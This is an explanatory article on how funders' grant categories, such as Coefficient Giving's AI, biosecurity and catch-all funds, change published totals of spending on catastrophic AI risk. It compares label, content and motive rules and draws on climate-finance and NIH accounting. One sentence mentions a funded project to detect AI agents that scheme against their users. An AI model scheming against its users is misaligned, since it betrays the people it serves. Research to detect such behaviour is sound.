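# What Counts as Spending on Catastrophic AI Risk: How Funders' Categories Change the Total

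## How funders label grants, and why the label affects the total

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on a global scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Governments, AI companies and a fairly small group of philanthropic funders spend money on reducing it. The philanthropic funders pay for technical research, policy work, and the courses and fellowships that bring people into the field. Donors and researchers often want to know how much these funders spend, and the answer is usually given as one dollar figure per year.

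No accounting standard defines what counts as spending on catastrophic AI risk. Anyone compiling a total has to rely on funders' own records, and funders categorize grants to suit their own work. Grants made largely out of concern about AI may be labeled as forecasting or biosecurity, and counting them can more than double the reported total.

### From a grant list to a total

Large grantmakers publish their grants as a list. On Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page, a typical example, every row gave a title, a recipient, one focus area, an amount and a date. To calculate a total, a compiler picks a year, keeps the rows with the relevant category label (the programme, fund or focus area under which the funder files the grant) and adds up the amounts.

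*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who pays for AI safety work, added up the public grants for 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, under two labels, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. The total was roughly $400 million. Including the second label was a judgement call. Counting only the first would have given a narrow total, which covers only grants under an AI label, or only some of those. Adding the second moves the sum towards an inclusive total, which also counts grants under other labels when AI risk largely motivates them.

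The method can also miscount spending for ordinary bookkeeping reasons. Some grants never reach the public list, and the bulletin's compiler did not know how much Coefficient Giving had spent on AI safety through grants it keeps private. A list sorted by award date also puts all of a multi-year grant in its first year. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported one such grant, a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. Funders also give to one another. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, from the donation platform Giving What We Can, reports that its Risks and Resilience Fund has relied on two other funds to spend its money since 2023, so anyone who adds up all three lists counts some dollars twice.

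A careful compiler can deal with most of this by spreading long grants over their term and removing transfers between funders. Labels are harder to deal with because, however carefully the individual grants are recorded, the compiler must still decide which of the funders' categories to include.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving is a US grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) puts its giving so far at $7 billion, with $2 billion to come in 2026, across causes that include global health and animal welfare.

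Three of its present funds matter for a total of AI-risk spending:

- Navigating Transformative AI supports technical safety research, AI governance and policy, and capacity building, as Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* sets out. Capacity building is another name for field-building: work that brings people into a field and supports them there.
- Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness works against catastrophic biological risks, especially those that new technology creates. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page counts more than 140 grants and over $260 million.
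- Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities takes work on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), meaning risks of severe harm to people worldwide, that belongs to neither of the other two. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page counts more than 250 grants and over $400 million.

By the funds' own counts, the leftover category has given away more than the biosecurity fund, so a compiler who skips it because its name does not mention AI leaves out a lot of money.

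Coefficient Giving reports $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and expects more than $1 billion for 2026. It counts biosecurity separately ($65 million in 2025). The AI label does not mention policy, although the post that reports these figures also describes an AI policy team in Washington. Readers cannot tell from the label whether the $351 million includes that team's grants.

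Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019. Its stated purpose, the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, is far wider than AI, but most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts SFF's AI safety giving in 2025 at $35 million across 89 grants.

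The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in August 2026. It was a mixed fund, meaning that it paid for several causes from a single pot. Its remit was broadly longtermist, covering anything that might shape humanity's distant future, but *Closing the LTFF* (2026) says that in practice it had become mostly a fund for AI risk. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. The launch post, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), puts the LTFF's total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million.

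Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors on where to give. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, citing a Longview staff member, reports that it directed over $60 million in 2025. Longview also runs its own funds, including a Frontier AI Fund, a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which is closing. Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page reports that this fund has granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022 for work on advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons.

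These funders differ enormously in size, so a compiler gains most by checking how the largest ones label their grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation (alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). That is nearly as much as everything Coefficient Giving reported under its AI heading for 2024, and more than four times what the LTFF gave away in its whole existence. A change in how Coefficient Giving files its grants will therefore show in a total for the field, while the choice between counting all of the LTFF or two-thirds of it will barely affect the figure.

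More donors are on the way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in autumn 2026, and WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many of its employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and nobody yet knows which causes they will choose. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, already has a category called AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. This category matches none of Coefficient Giving's three, so anyone adding the two funders' spending together will have to split it.

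### What a label is for

Inside a grantmaking organisation, a grant's label determines, among other things, which team decides on it. Coefficient Giving organises most of its AI teams by theme, but Claire Zabel leads one that plans for the case where transformative AI arrives within a few years. A typical grant there now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Under such an arrangement, a grant's label probably partly reflects who received the proposal first.

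A label can also show where a grant's money came from. Longview Philanthropy explains in its account of the granting process that, after it approves a recommendation, the money may come from a donor's own foundation, from a donor-advised fund (an account that holds money already set aside for charity), or from one of Longview's funds. The recipient does the same work in every case, but the grant may appear in a family foundation's accounts, in the records of the Frontier AI Fund, or in no public list.

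Funders also choose labels with donors in mind. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it turned its focus areas into funds that outside donors can support individually. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* ties the new name to this growing work with multiple donors, and reports that the organisation directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the year before. A fund that has to attract money needs a scope its donors recognise and a name they trust. Similar concerns shaped the decision to retire the LTFF's name. EA Funds could have given the name to the new team, but *Closing the LTFF* says it chose not to mainly because the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team under the same name would have started with a reputation it had not earned. That was honest towards donors, but it was not a decision about keeping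 spending comparable from one year to the next.

Statistics would need categories that do not overlap, with definitions that are based on the content of the work and stay the same over time. By design, Coefficient Giving's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund does not meet these requirements. It covers whatever "falls outside our dedicated AI and biosecurity funds", yet Coefficient Giving names advanced AI and bioengineering as its primary focus among the risks it might address. A catch-all fund makes sense for a grantmaker because it keeps good proposals from being missed when no other team covers them, but it also makes a missing AI label weak evidence about why a grant was made.

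Even a sensible label puts each grant under one heading, and many grants have two purposes. Global Shield, an advocacy group, received $2.32 million for a grant titled "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy". Open Philanthropy lists the grant on its biosecurity page but gives its focus area as Potential Risks from Advanced AI. One run of 25 grants on that page adds up to about $34.4 million, but only $32.1 million of it is biosecurity if the compiler goes by the printed focus area. Someone totalling AI grants would count the whole $2.32 million as AI spending, although the title refers to catastrophic risks in general. Anyone who then added the page's total to the AI total would count Global Shield's grant twice.

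Searching grant titles for the word "AI" does not solve the problem. In June 2026, Coefficient Giving opened a call for proposals titled Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI, with $10–30 million to allocate. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the call as seeking work that helps AI improve human health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. The call also covers risks, but it focuses mainly on global health, and a keyword search would count the whole sum as spending on catastrophic risk.

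### The four disputed areas

Most disagreement over totals concerns four kinds of grant, of which field-building is the most familiar. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.04 million for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which trains people in machine-learning engineering for technical jobs in AI alignment. Although the course is plainly about AI risk, the funder filed the grant under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. A filter on the AI label would therefore miss it.

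Forecasting grants pay for estimates of what will happen and when. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which shut down when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, gave $250,000 towards a survey by the research group AI Impacts on when AI will exceed human performance. People who count such a survey as spending on AI risk do so because it may help a funder or a government decide how soon to act, although the survey itself makes no AI system safer.

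General existential-risk research covers catastrophes as a class, or several of them at once. For example, Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities supports academic research fellowships, and a fellow might spend a year studying how societies fail to prepare for disasters of any kind, with AI as one case among several. Such a grant may include AI spending that can't be measured from a list of grants.

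The fourth area is the overlap between AI and biosecurity, which covers work on how AI changes the risk of biological catastrophe, or on the defences against it. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, has funded a California Institute of Technology project on AI-driven detection of biological threats. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists this grant alongside a project to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, so the biodetection money carries an AI label. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team also cited AI when it called for proposals in spring 2026, warning that AI could make novel biological weapons easier to build (*Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, 2026). Grants from that call, however, will come out of a biosecurity programme.

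Funders disagree about where these areas belong. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* places field-building and forecasting within the new fund's primary focus, as support for technical safety and governance, and includes biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. If that fund had existed in January 2025 and paid for ARENA, the same course would have been recorded as AI spending.

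## Choosing what counts: by label, by content or by motive

Someone totalling the spending can count whatever each funder filed under AI, even though funders' labels differ. They can also count grants by what the work is about, or by whether the funder paid for it because of AI risk. The three rules usually give the same result for an alignment research grant from an AI programme, but different results for much of the money in the four disputed areas.

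### One grant under the three rules

Suppose a funder gives a university centre $1 million to study how societies could recover from global disasters, and files the grant under general catastrophic risk. The centre plans to spend 30% of the money on disasters that AI might cause, and the rest on pandemics, volcanic eruptions and emergency planning. In an internal memo, the grantmaker writes that AI was the main reason for the grant and that the funder would otherwise have paid only $200,000.

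A compiler who classifies spending by label counts none of this hypothetical grant. One who classifies by content counts $300,000, and one who classifies by motive counts $800,000, the amount the funder would not have given if it had not been worried about AI.

The label rule requires only the public grant list, and two people who apply it to the same list should reach the same answer. But it makes the compiler adopt each funder's definitions and add up the results as if those definitions matched. For instance, the total would include work on how AI affects young people, because the OpenAI Foundation puts it under AI resilience, but would leave out Coefficient Giving's money for ARENA.

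A compiler who classifies grants by content needs a work plan or a budget, and public lists seldom include either. Sometimes even the funder doesn't know how the money will be divided. In spring 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and let RAND's chief executive decide how to spend both sums, according to reporting quoted in Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). The awards alone therefore didn't show how much of the $15.5 million would pay for work on AI.

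Even with a good description of the work, whoever compiles the total has to decide how closely the work must relate to catastrophic AI risk. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates what universities contribute to AI safety. The lower bound of $220,000 covers only academics from effective altruism (EA), a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can using evidence and reason. The upper bound, which also includes other academics, is $64 million, nearly 300 times as much. McAleese settled on about $1 million a year.

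Motive is the hardest of the three to document. Public lists usually omit the reasons for a grant, so the compiler has to find a published write-up or ask the funder, whose account may have changed since the grant. Joint motives also make it unclear which total a grant belongs in. If the funder in the example would have refused the centre unless the plan covered both AI and pandemics, the whole $1 million depended on each reason and could be counted in full in both an AI total and a biosecurity total.

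The motive rule also leaves out relevant work funded for other reasons. McAleese reports that the US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Most of the $20 million could count by content, since the programme covers subjects such as making AI systems robust and working out how they reach their outputs, but only Open Philanthropy's $5 million clearly counts by motive.

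### The rules behind earlier estimates

Most published totals for the field mix these rules. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up organisations' budgets instead of grants. It included only organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. If an organisation did this only part of the time, the author estimated the relevant share from its list of projects. The survey therefore used motive to decide which organisations to include and content to decide how much of their budgets to count. It left out near-term AI policy, as well as verification and auditing research done for other reasons.

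The survey's totals were $1.75 million for 2014 and $6.56 million for 2016, including rough estimates for company safety researchers at $300,000 each. McAleese later cited the survey for a 2017 total of about $9 million, but the survey's forecast for that year was $10.5 million, which its author called a very loose guess.

*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, relied mainly on labels to estimate that $40 million was spent on potential risks from AI in 2019. Most of the data came from Open Philanthropy's own categories, averaged over 2017–2019 because its grants are large and irregular. The author guessed that other donors to long-term causes and the effective altruism (EA) community gave $30 million a year in total, and divided that sum between causes by impression. Biosecurity ($41 million) and the EA community ($26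 million) were counted separately. The estimate excluded donors who do not give "under the banner of effective altruism", a boundary the author called very vague.

McAleese defines AI safety by content, as research focused on reducing risks from advanced AI, and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market. The grants behind the figures are more varied than this definition suggests. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023, for example, include $245,000 for SERI MATS, a training programme, and $6.9 million in general support for Epoch. The definition describes the field's aim reasonably well, but treating the total as a measure of research alone would overestimate research spending.

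In the same overview, Open Philanthropy and SFF together account for about $76 million in 2023. The field clearly grew, but the figures of $10.5 million, $40 million and $76 million can't show how fast spending rose, because they count different things. The earliest covers recipients' budgets, including company teams', the middle one covers donors in one movement, and the latest covers two grantmakers.

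### Putting the rules into a formula

Whichever rule the compiler picks, the arithmetic is the same:

**Total = L + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ**

L is the sum of grants under an AI label. Each A is the amount in one disputed category, and each w is that category's weight, the share from 0 to 100% that the compiler counts. Each dollar must appear only once, either in L or in one A. A compiler who wants a total narrower than L can move part of L, such as policy grants, into a disputed category with a low weight.

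Under the content rule, a weight of 40% means that 40% of the work concerns AI risk, while under the motive rule it means that 40% of the money depended on concern about AI. The same category can reasonably have a low weight under the content rule and a high one under the motive rule, so a published weight is of little use unless the compiler also names the rule.

The 2019 figures from 80,000 Hours show how the formula behaves. The weights below are invented for the arithmetic.

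| Category in 2019 | Amount ($ million) | Weight | Counted ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential risks from AI | 40 | 100% | 40.0 |
| Biosecurity | 41 | 10% | 4.1 |
| EA, rationality and cause prioritisation | 26 | 50% | 13.0 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 11 | 25% | 2.8 |
| Total | 118 | | 59.9 |

The total is $40 million if every disputed weight is set to zero and $118 million if they are all set to 100%. Changing the weight for biosecurity by ten percentage points moves the total by $4.1 million, while the same change for other catastrophic risks moves it by $1.1 million. It therefore makes sense to focus most on categories that are both large and uncertain.

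Many compilers will prefer to count each category in full or not at all, which lets readers see exactly which grants are in the total and check them. The drawback is that a small change in the cutoff can change the total a lot. With the same weights from the table, counting every category that is at least half about AI gives $66 million, while counting only those that are more than half about AI gives $40 million.

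Partial weights avoid the jump, but readers cannot look up a weight of 50% anywhere, and the weight goes out of date when the mix of grants in the category changes. A workable compromise is to read each grant in a disputed category, mark it as in or out, and use the share of dollars marked "in" as the category's weight. This produces a list that others can check, but it takes longer and still requires a yes-or-no decision on grants like the university centre's.

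### How climate aid and medical research handle the problem

Governments that report climate aid have used partial weights for years. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a system of "Rio markers" in which donors score each aid project by whether climate is its principal objective, a significant objective or not an objective. Most donors then use these scores to calculate the climate finance they report to the UN climate convention. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024) describes how 30 members of its aid committee calculate their figures. Twenty apply fixed weights as their main method, six adjust the figures in more detailed ways, and four do not start from the Rio marker scores.

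Among members with fixed weights, all but Switzerland count 100% of a project's funding when climate is its principal objective; Switzerland counts 85%. When climate is a significant objective, most count between 30% and 50%, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia count 100%. A $10 million project scored as significant would add $3 million to Canada's reported climate finance, $5 million to Germany's and $10 million to Poland's. The Slovak Republic reviews each marked project by hand and counts either all of it or none.

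Donors that assess projects individually offer the more useful lesson for AI totals. France's main development agency most often counts 22% or 23% of a project with a significant climate objective, depending on whether the project helps people adapt to climate change or cuts emissions. Other French agencies count a flat 40% of such projects. Finland also assesses projects case by case and most often counts 10% or 20%. The Netherlands normally counts 40%, but when it separately assessed a small selection of larger programmes, the shares ranged from 1% to 27%. The most common share is not an average, and these projects were not a random sample. Still, the figures suggest that when a project is only partly about a goal, the share that serves the goal is often smaller than people assume when they pick a round number. Anyone compiling an AI total should probably read some of the grants before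 counting 50% of every mixed category.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, used to let each institute sort its spending according to its own mission, much as AI funders do now. For spending from 2008 onwards, NIH introduced shared definitions, which are lists of scientific terms that software matches against project descriptions. This is a content rule, with a few exceptions. The Drug Abuse category, for example, follows a label rule because it covers all the spending of the National Institute on Drug Abuse and nothing else.

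NIH counts each project in full in every category that fits, rather than using partial weights, because it sees no accurate and uniform way to divide a project's costs. It gives the hypothetical example of a study of depression in older men with diabetes, which would count under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. If that study cost $1 million, it would add $4 million to the four categories' combined total.

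NIH (2026) reports 332 categories for fiscal year 2025, up from 215 for 2008. NIH warns in *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) that the category amounts do not add up to its total funding, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) puts at about $47 billion.

A compiler could treat AI grants the same way and report all the money in grants that relate to AI risk at all, so the university centre's $1 million would count in full. The figure would not mislead as long as nobody added it to a biosecurity total compiled in the same way, or divided it by all philanthropic giving to get AI's share. Those uses require weights that add up to no more than 100% for each grant.

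### Matching the rule to the question

Much of the disagreement over the right total is about what the total is for. One common purpose is to judge how neglected a problem is, meaning how little effort already goes into it. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* lists neglectedness, along with importance and tractability, among the criteria Coefficient Giving often uses to assess grants. The content rule suits this purpose best, and it should cover governments, companies and universities as well as philanthropists. A good alignment paper makes the problem less neglected whether or not its funder was worried about catastrophe. McAleese estimates that four AI companies contribute about $32 million a year, and cites another estimate in which universities contribute roughly as much as EA does. A total that counts only philanthropy leaves out these contributions and makes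 AI risk look more neglected than it is.

Someone who wants to measure donors' spending on direct research should also classify it by content, but leave out courses, events and advocacy. Funders' headline figures are a poor guide to this spending. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 combines technical safety and security with field-building, so it overstates spending on direct research by an amount that outsiders cannot work out from the total alone.

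Motive matters most for estimating how much influence a donor's money buys. A donor who wants to change how a government thinks about AI can fund a fellowship, a forecasting group or a laboratory, and the label on the grant makes little difference to the result. By this standard, both of RAND's grants are relevant if worry about AI was a large part of the reason for each. Content still matters, since some activities reach officials and others don't, but a count limited to grants labeled as AI will miss a good deal of the relevant spending.

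### The case for a narrow total and the case for an inclusive one

The best argument for a narrow total is that other people can check it. A compiler who counts only AI-labelled grants doesn't have to guess at anyone's reasons, and a reader who disagrees can point to a particular grant. A compiler who adds disputed categories has to defend a weight for each, and can usually find weights that produce whatever large or small number they want. A narrow total also excludes money that belongs to other fields. Many people who work on pandemics would do the same work if AI did not exist, and it would be odd to report their budgets as AI spending because a donor had AI in mind.

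A narrow total, on the other hand, can measure the wrong quantity precisely. If it counts only grants under one label, it can leave out money that the same people gave for the same reason. It can be too high if the label also covers grants that have little to do with catastrophe, but for a funder with several large programmes next to its AI programme, it is more likely to be too low. For example, this year's total may leave out a training course that brought researchers into the field, while next year's total includes their salaries.

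Some of the widest counts come from critics of AI-risk philanthropy. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) explains in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks was drawing on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, and puts the sum at more than $1 billion.

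A post by Weiss-Blatt, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, shows that much of that sum is $665 million said to belong to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Two earlier summaries of public data left this money out and reported totals of $500 million and $883 million. Adding it raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. McAleese describes the $665 million as a cryptocurrency donation that FLI received in 2021 and leaves it out of the yearly chart of AI safety funding.

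Weiss-Blatt's wide scope is defensible for measuring influence. If a handful of donors pay for the research, fellowships and campaigns in a policy debate, it is fair to count their total spending and the money their grantees hold in reserve. Counting the FLI donation as spending is much harder to defend. A nonprofit can spend a donation over many years, on AI or on something else, so the $665 million is a measure of FLI's potential resources and a poor measure of work done. The totals also cover several years, so they aren't comparable with an annual figure.

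Even a correct sum would not establish Sacks's larger claim. Roytburg quotes Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA and finds the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics do. Roytburg also notes that the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate. A total measures how much a group of donors gave. Showing that the money changed public opinion would require separate evidence about opinion.

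### Comparing spending on catastrophic risk with spending on present harms

Critics also use these totals to argue that catastrophic risk draws money and attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions or the loss of privacy. This is reasonable to measure, but the comparison is valid only if the compiler uses the same rule to count spending on both kinds of harm.

Suppose catastrophic risk and present harms each have $40 million under an obvious label and another $60 million elsewhere, half of it relevant. The money elsewhere might be under biosecurity or forecasting for catastrophic risk, and under civil rights, consumer protection or labour for present harms. The narrow rule gives a total of $40 million for each side, and the inclusive rule gives $70 million for each. A compiler who knows one field much better than the other may find the relevant money under other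 labels only in the familiar field, and report $70 million against $40 million, a gap that comes entirely from the method.

The description of a total also has to match what the total includes. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that works on the effects of automated systems, cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) as a sign of how much the prospect of superintelligence shapes funding, and describes the money as going to AI safety research focused on alignment. In McAleese, $336 million is everything Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety since 2017, including general support for Epoch, which tracks AI progress. A fair counterpart would be everything a comparable funder had given over the same years to reduce present harms, including training and general support. Comparing the $336 million with one year of research grants on algorithmic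 bias would exaggerate the difference.

Some work addresses both present harms and catastrophic risk. Research that makes AI systems easier to audit may help catch a discriminatory hiring tool now and a dangerous system later. Someone compiling totals can count this work in full in both categories or divide it between them, but assigning it all to one would partly decide the result in advance.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 call on global health and transformative AI is a good test because a careless compiler could misclassify its $10–30 million. By label, the money is outside the AI programme. Columbia University's *Coefficient Giving*, a notice for researchers, links to the call under the funder's Global Health and Wellbeing Opportunities fund.

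The call's content is about AI but not catastrophe. Coefficient Giving suggests projects such as helping poorer countries to collect taxes when AI reduces income from labour, or preparing clinical trials for many more new drugs. It also says it wants work on outcomes short of catastrophe or extinction, and contrasts this with the focus of its Navigating Transformative AI fund.

The call has a weight of zero under all three rules. The motive rule is the easiest to misapply, because AI was plainly the funder's reason for opening the call. For this total, the motive must be concern about catastrophic AI risk, which the funder has ruled out as the call's focus.

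Misclassifying the call would barely change a total for catastrophic risk, because even the full $30 million is less than 3% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to spend under its AI heading in 2026. The call belongs in a total for AI's less extreme effects, where $30 million could be a large share.

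## Counting field-building and community grants

Field-building probably affects the total more than any other disputed area. Asya Bergal writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that her team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025. That is more than twice what Coefficient Giving reports for biosecurity that year. Counting only half of the team's grants lowers a total by $75 million, about double what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI safety in the same year.

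Bergal's team ran what Open Philanthropy called its Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme. Adding the team's $150 million to Coefficient Giving's headline figure of $351 million for 2025 would probably count some grants twice, because the headline figure already includes field-building. But counting only the entries labelled as AI in the grant lists would leave out most of the programme.

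### What the programme pays for

Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme aims to increase the number of people who try to prevent global catastrophes, and to help them do it. Its page reports more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million, an average of roughly $350,000. Until 2023 the team was called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), and it has continued to support the EA movement.

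The team runs two open calls for applications. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is for AI projects. *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk* is for conferences, courses and fellowships on effective altruism, biosecurity, forecasting and catastrophic risk in general, and it sends applicants with AI projects to the AI call.

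Under the AI call, the team pays for training, such as BlueDot's online courses on AI safety and governance, and MATS, a research and seminar programme in Berkeley. It also pays for workshops, retreats, discussion groups, and books, podcasts and videos about advanced AI. Career advice, such as that from 80,000 Hours, is in scope, as are shared offices and online forums. University groups apply through a separate page.

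Coefficient Giving does not intend the call mainly for direct work such as technical research, but writes that "we expect many grants to have both direct and capacity-building components". An academic lab is unlikely to get money for its general research this way, but could get it for a training programme it hosts. If a project fits another team's call, the funder prefers that the applicant apply there, and it may redirect the application itself. A fellowship in AI governance could therefore end up under either label, depending on which team handled it.

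Research fellowships are the most common kind of grant that combines field-building with research. Someone who spends a summer on an alignment project is both learning to do research and producing it. A total for direct research should therefore include part of the fellowship's cost, while a total for all spending on AI risk should include all of it.

Bergal says the team's biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that hosts AI safety organisations. Few people would dispute that funding a MATS cohort counts as AI spending. Grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism are harder to classify because it serves a movement that also works on global poverty and animal welfare.

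### What staff have said about the motive

In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), the team's leader, Claire Zabel, described its goal as growing the pool of people who could work on longtermist priorities such as reducing existential risk. She did not present the programme as an AI programme. Her list of projects on which the team could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more included courses and student groups aimed specifically at AI safety, but also translating EA ideas for readers outside the English-speaking West and advertising existing EA content. A weight for 2022 based on content should therefore be well below 100%.

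Zabel added in a footnote that the team sometimes funded projects for their value to the movement, even though the people running them had other aims. The motive rule and the content rule give those grants different weights, and further research into the grants cannot resolve the difference.

A year later, Zabel (2023) was more explicit in *EA and Longtermism*. She called helping humanity through the "imminent creation of potential transformative technologies" her professional priority, and argued that recruiters who shared it should talk more about existential risk and less about effective altruism. Part of her reasoning was about honesty, because she was uneasy about introducing people to effective altruism while wanting and expecting them to end up somewhere more specific. This is good evidence that some general EA outreach had a narrower purpose than its content suggests. But that purpose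 was existential risk, which for Zabel also includes engineered pandemics. She also wrote that the essay was not an official Open Philanthropy position.

When Open Philanthropy renamed the team in 2023, staff explained why in a public question-and-answer session, Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023). They didn't think anyone needed a longtermist philosophy to work on AI risks and biorisks, and they said the new name did not reflect a sharp break with past practice. This explanation, too, covers biorisks as well as AI risks, so a weight of 100% for these years is hard to support even under the motive rule.

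More recent statements put more emphasis on AI. In November 2025, when it split the programme's work between two funds, Coefficient Giving wrote that the programme "always had a mix" of AI-focused work and work that cut across risks. Bergal later described the team as "mostly focused on AI". She called it one of three major teams working on AI risk at Coefficient Giving, and its 11 staff make up a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity. A 2026 Coefficient Giving job advertisement also lists capacity building under Navigating Transformative AI, alongside technical safety and governance.

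Nobody on the team gives a percentage for the whole programme in these statements, but together they support a weight that rises over time. Zabel put the team's commitments at about $17 million for 2019, $26 million for 2020 and $60 million for 2021, and the total for 2025 was more than $150 million. A compiler who applied a 2021 weight to every year would make the biggest error in the years with the most money.

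### AI grants outside the AI label

ERA runs research fellowships in Cambridge, England. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,876,458 (about $2.34 million) for two ERA fellowship programmes on reducing risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships (2025)* places the grant under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. All of the funded work is about AI, as with ARENA's grant.

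ERA's earlier grants show why a compiler cannot assign each recipient a single content weight. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* describes a January 2023 grant of about $823,000 for students to research existential risks in general. By April 2024 the summer fellowship focused on advanced AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship*. The content weight therefore rose from some fraction to 100%, although the recipient and the programme stayed the same.

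The 2024 entry also seems to contain a conversion error. It lists £809,000 as about $833,000, or $1.03 to the pound, while the other two grants imply a rate of about $1.25. At $1.25, the grant was worth roughly $1 million.

Other grants under the capacity-building label vary more in how much they focus on AI. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — 2025 Summer Fellowship* (2025) funds a fellowship as purely about AI as ERA's. Two grants are only partly about AI. Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support (November 2024)* (2024) funds workshops for students, and Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) funds student research. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* has no stated connection with AI.

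| Recipient | Amount | Work | Share about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA (2025) | $2,344,072 | Fellowships on AI risk and an AI governance conference | All |
| Global Challenges Project | $496,000 | Student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity | Part |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $350,000 | AI safety research fellowship for up to 15 people | All |
| University of Chicago | $244,728 | Student research on AI and other existential risks | Part |
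| Rethink Priorities | $88,240 | Tests of branding for effective altruism and longtermism | None stated |

The University of Chicago grant came through the AI call, although students in the programme may work on other existential risks. A count based on the funder's motive could reasonably include the full grant, while the amount included in a count based on content would depend on what the students chose to study.

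Broad media grants are harder to place than any of these. Longterm Wiki's *ERA*, which also lists other grants from the same funder, includes three to Kurzgesagt, a popular science video channel, for $2.6 million, $3 million and $1.7 million between December 2021 and May 2023. The entries mention video production and translation but don't give a programme label or a subject. Kurzgesagt covers topics as different as black holes and the immune system, so a compiler would need to know which videos the grants funded before counting any of the $7.3 million.

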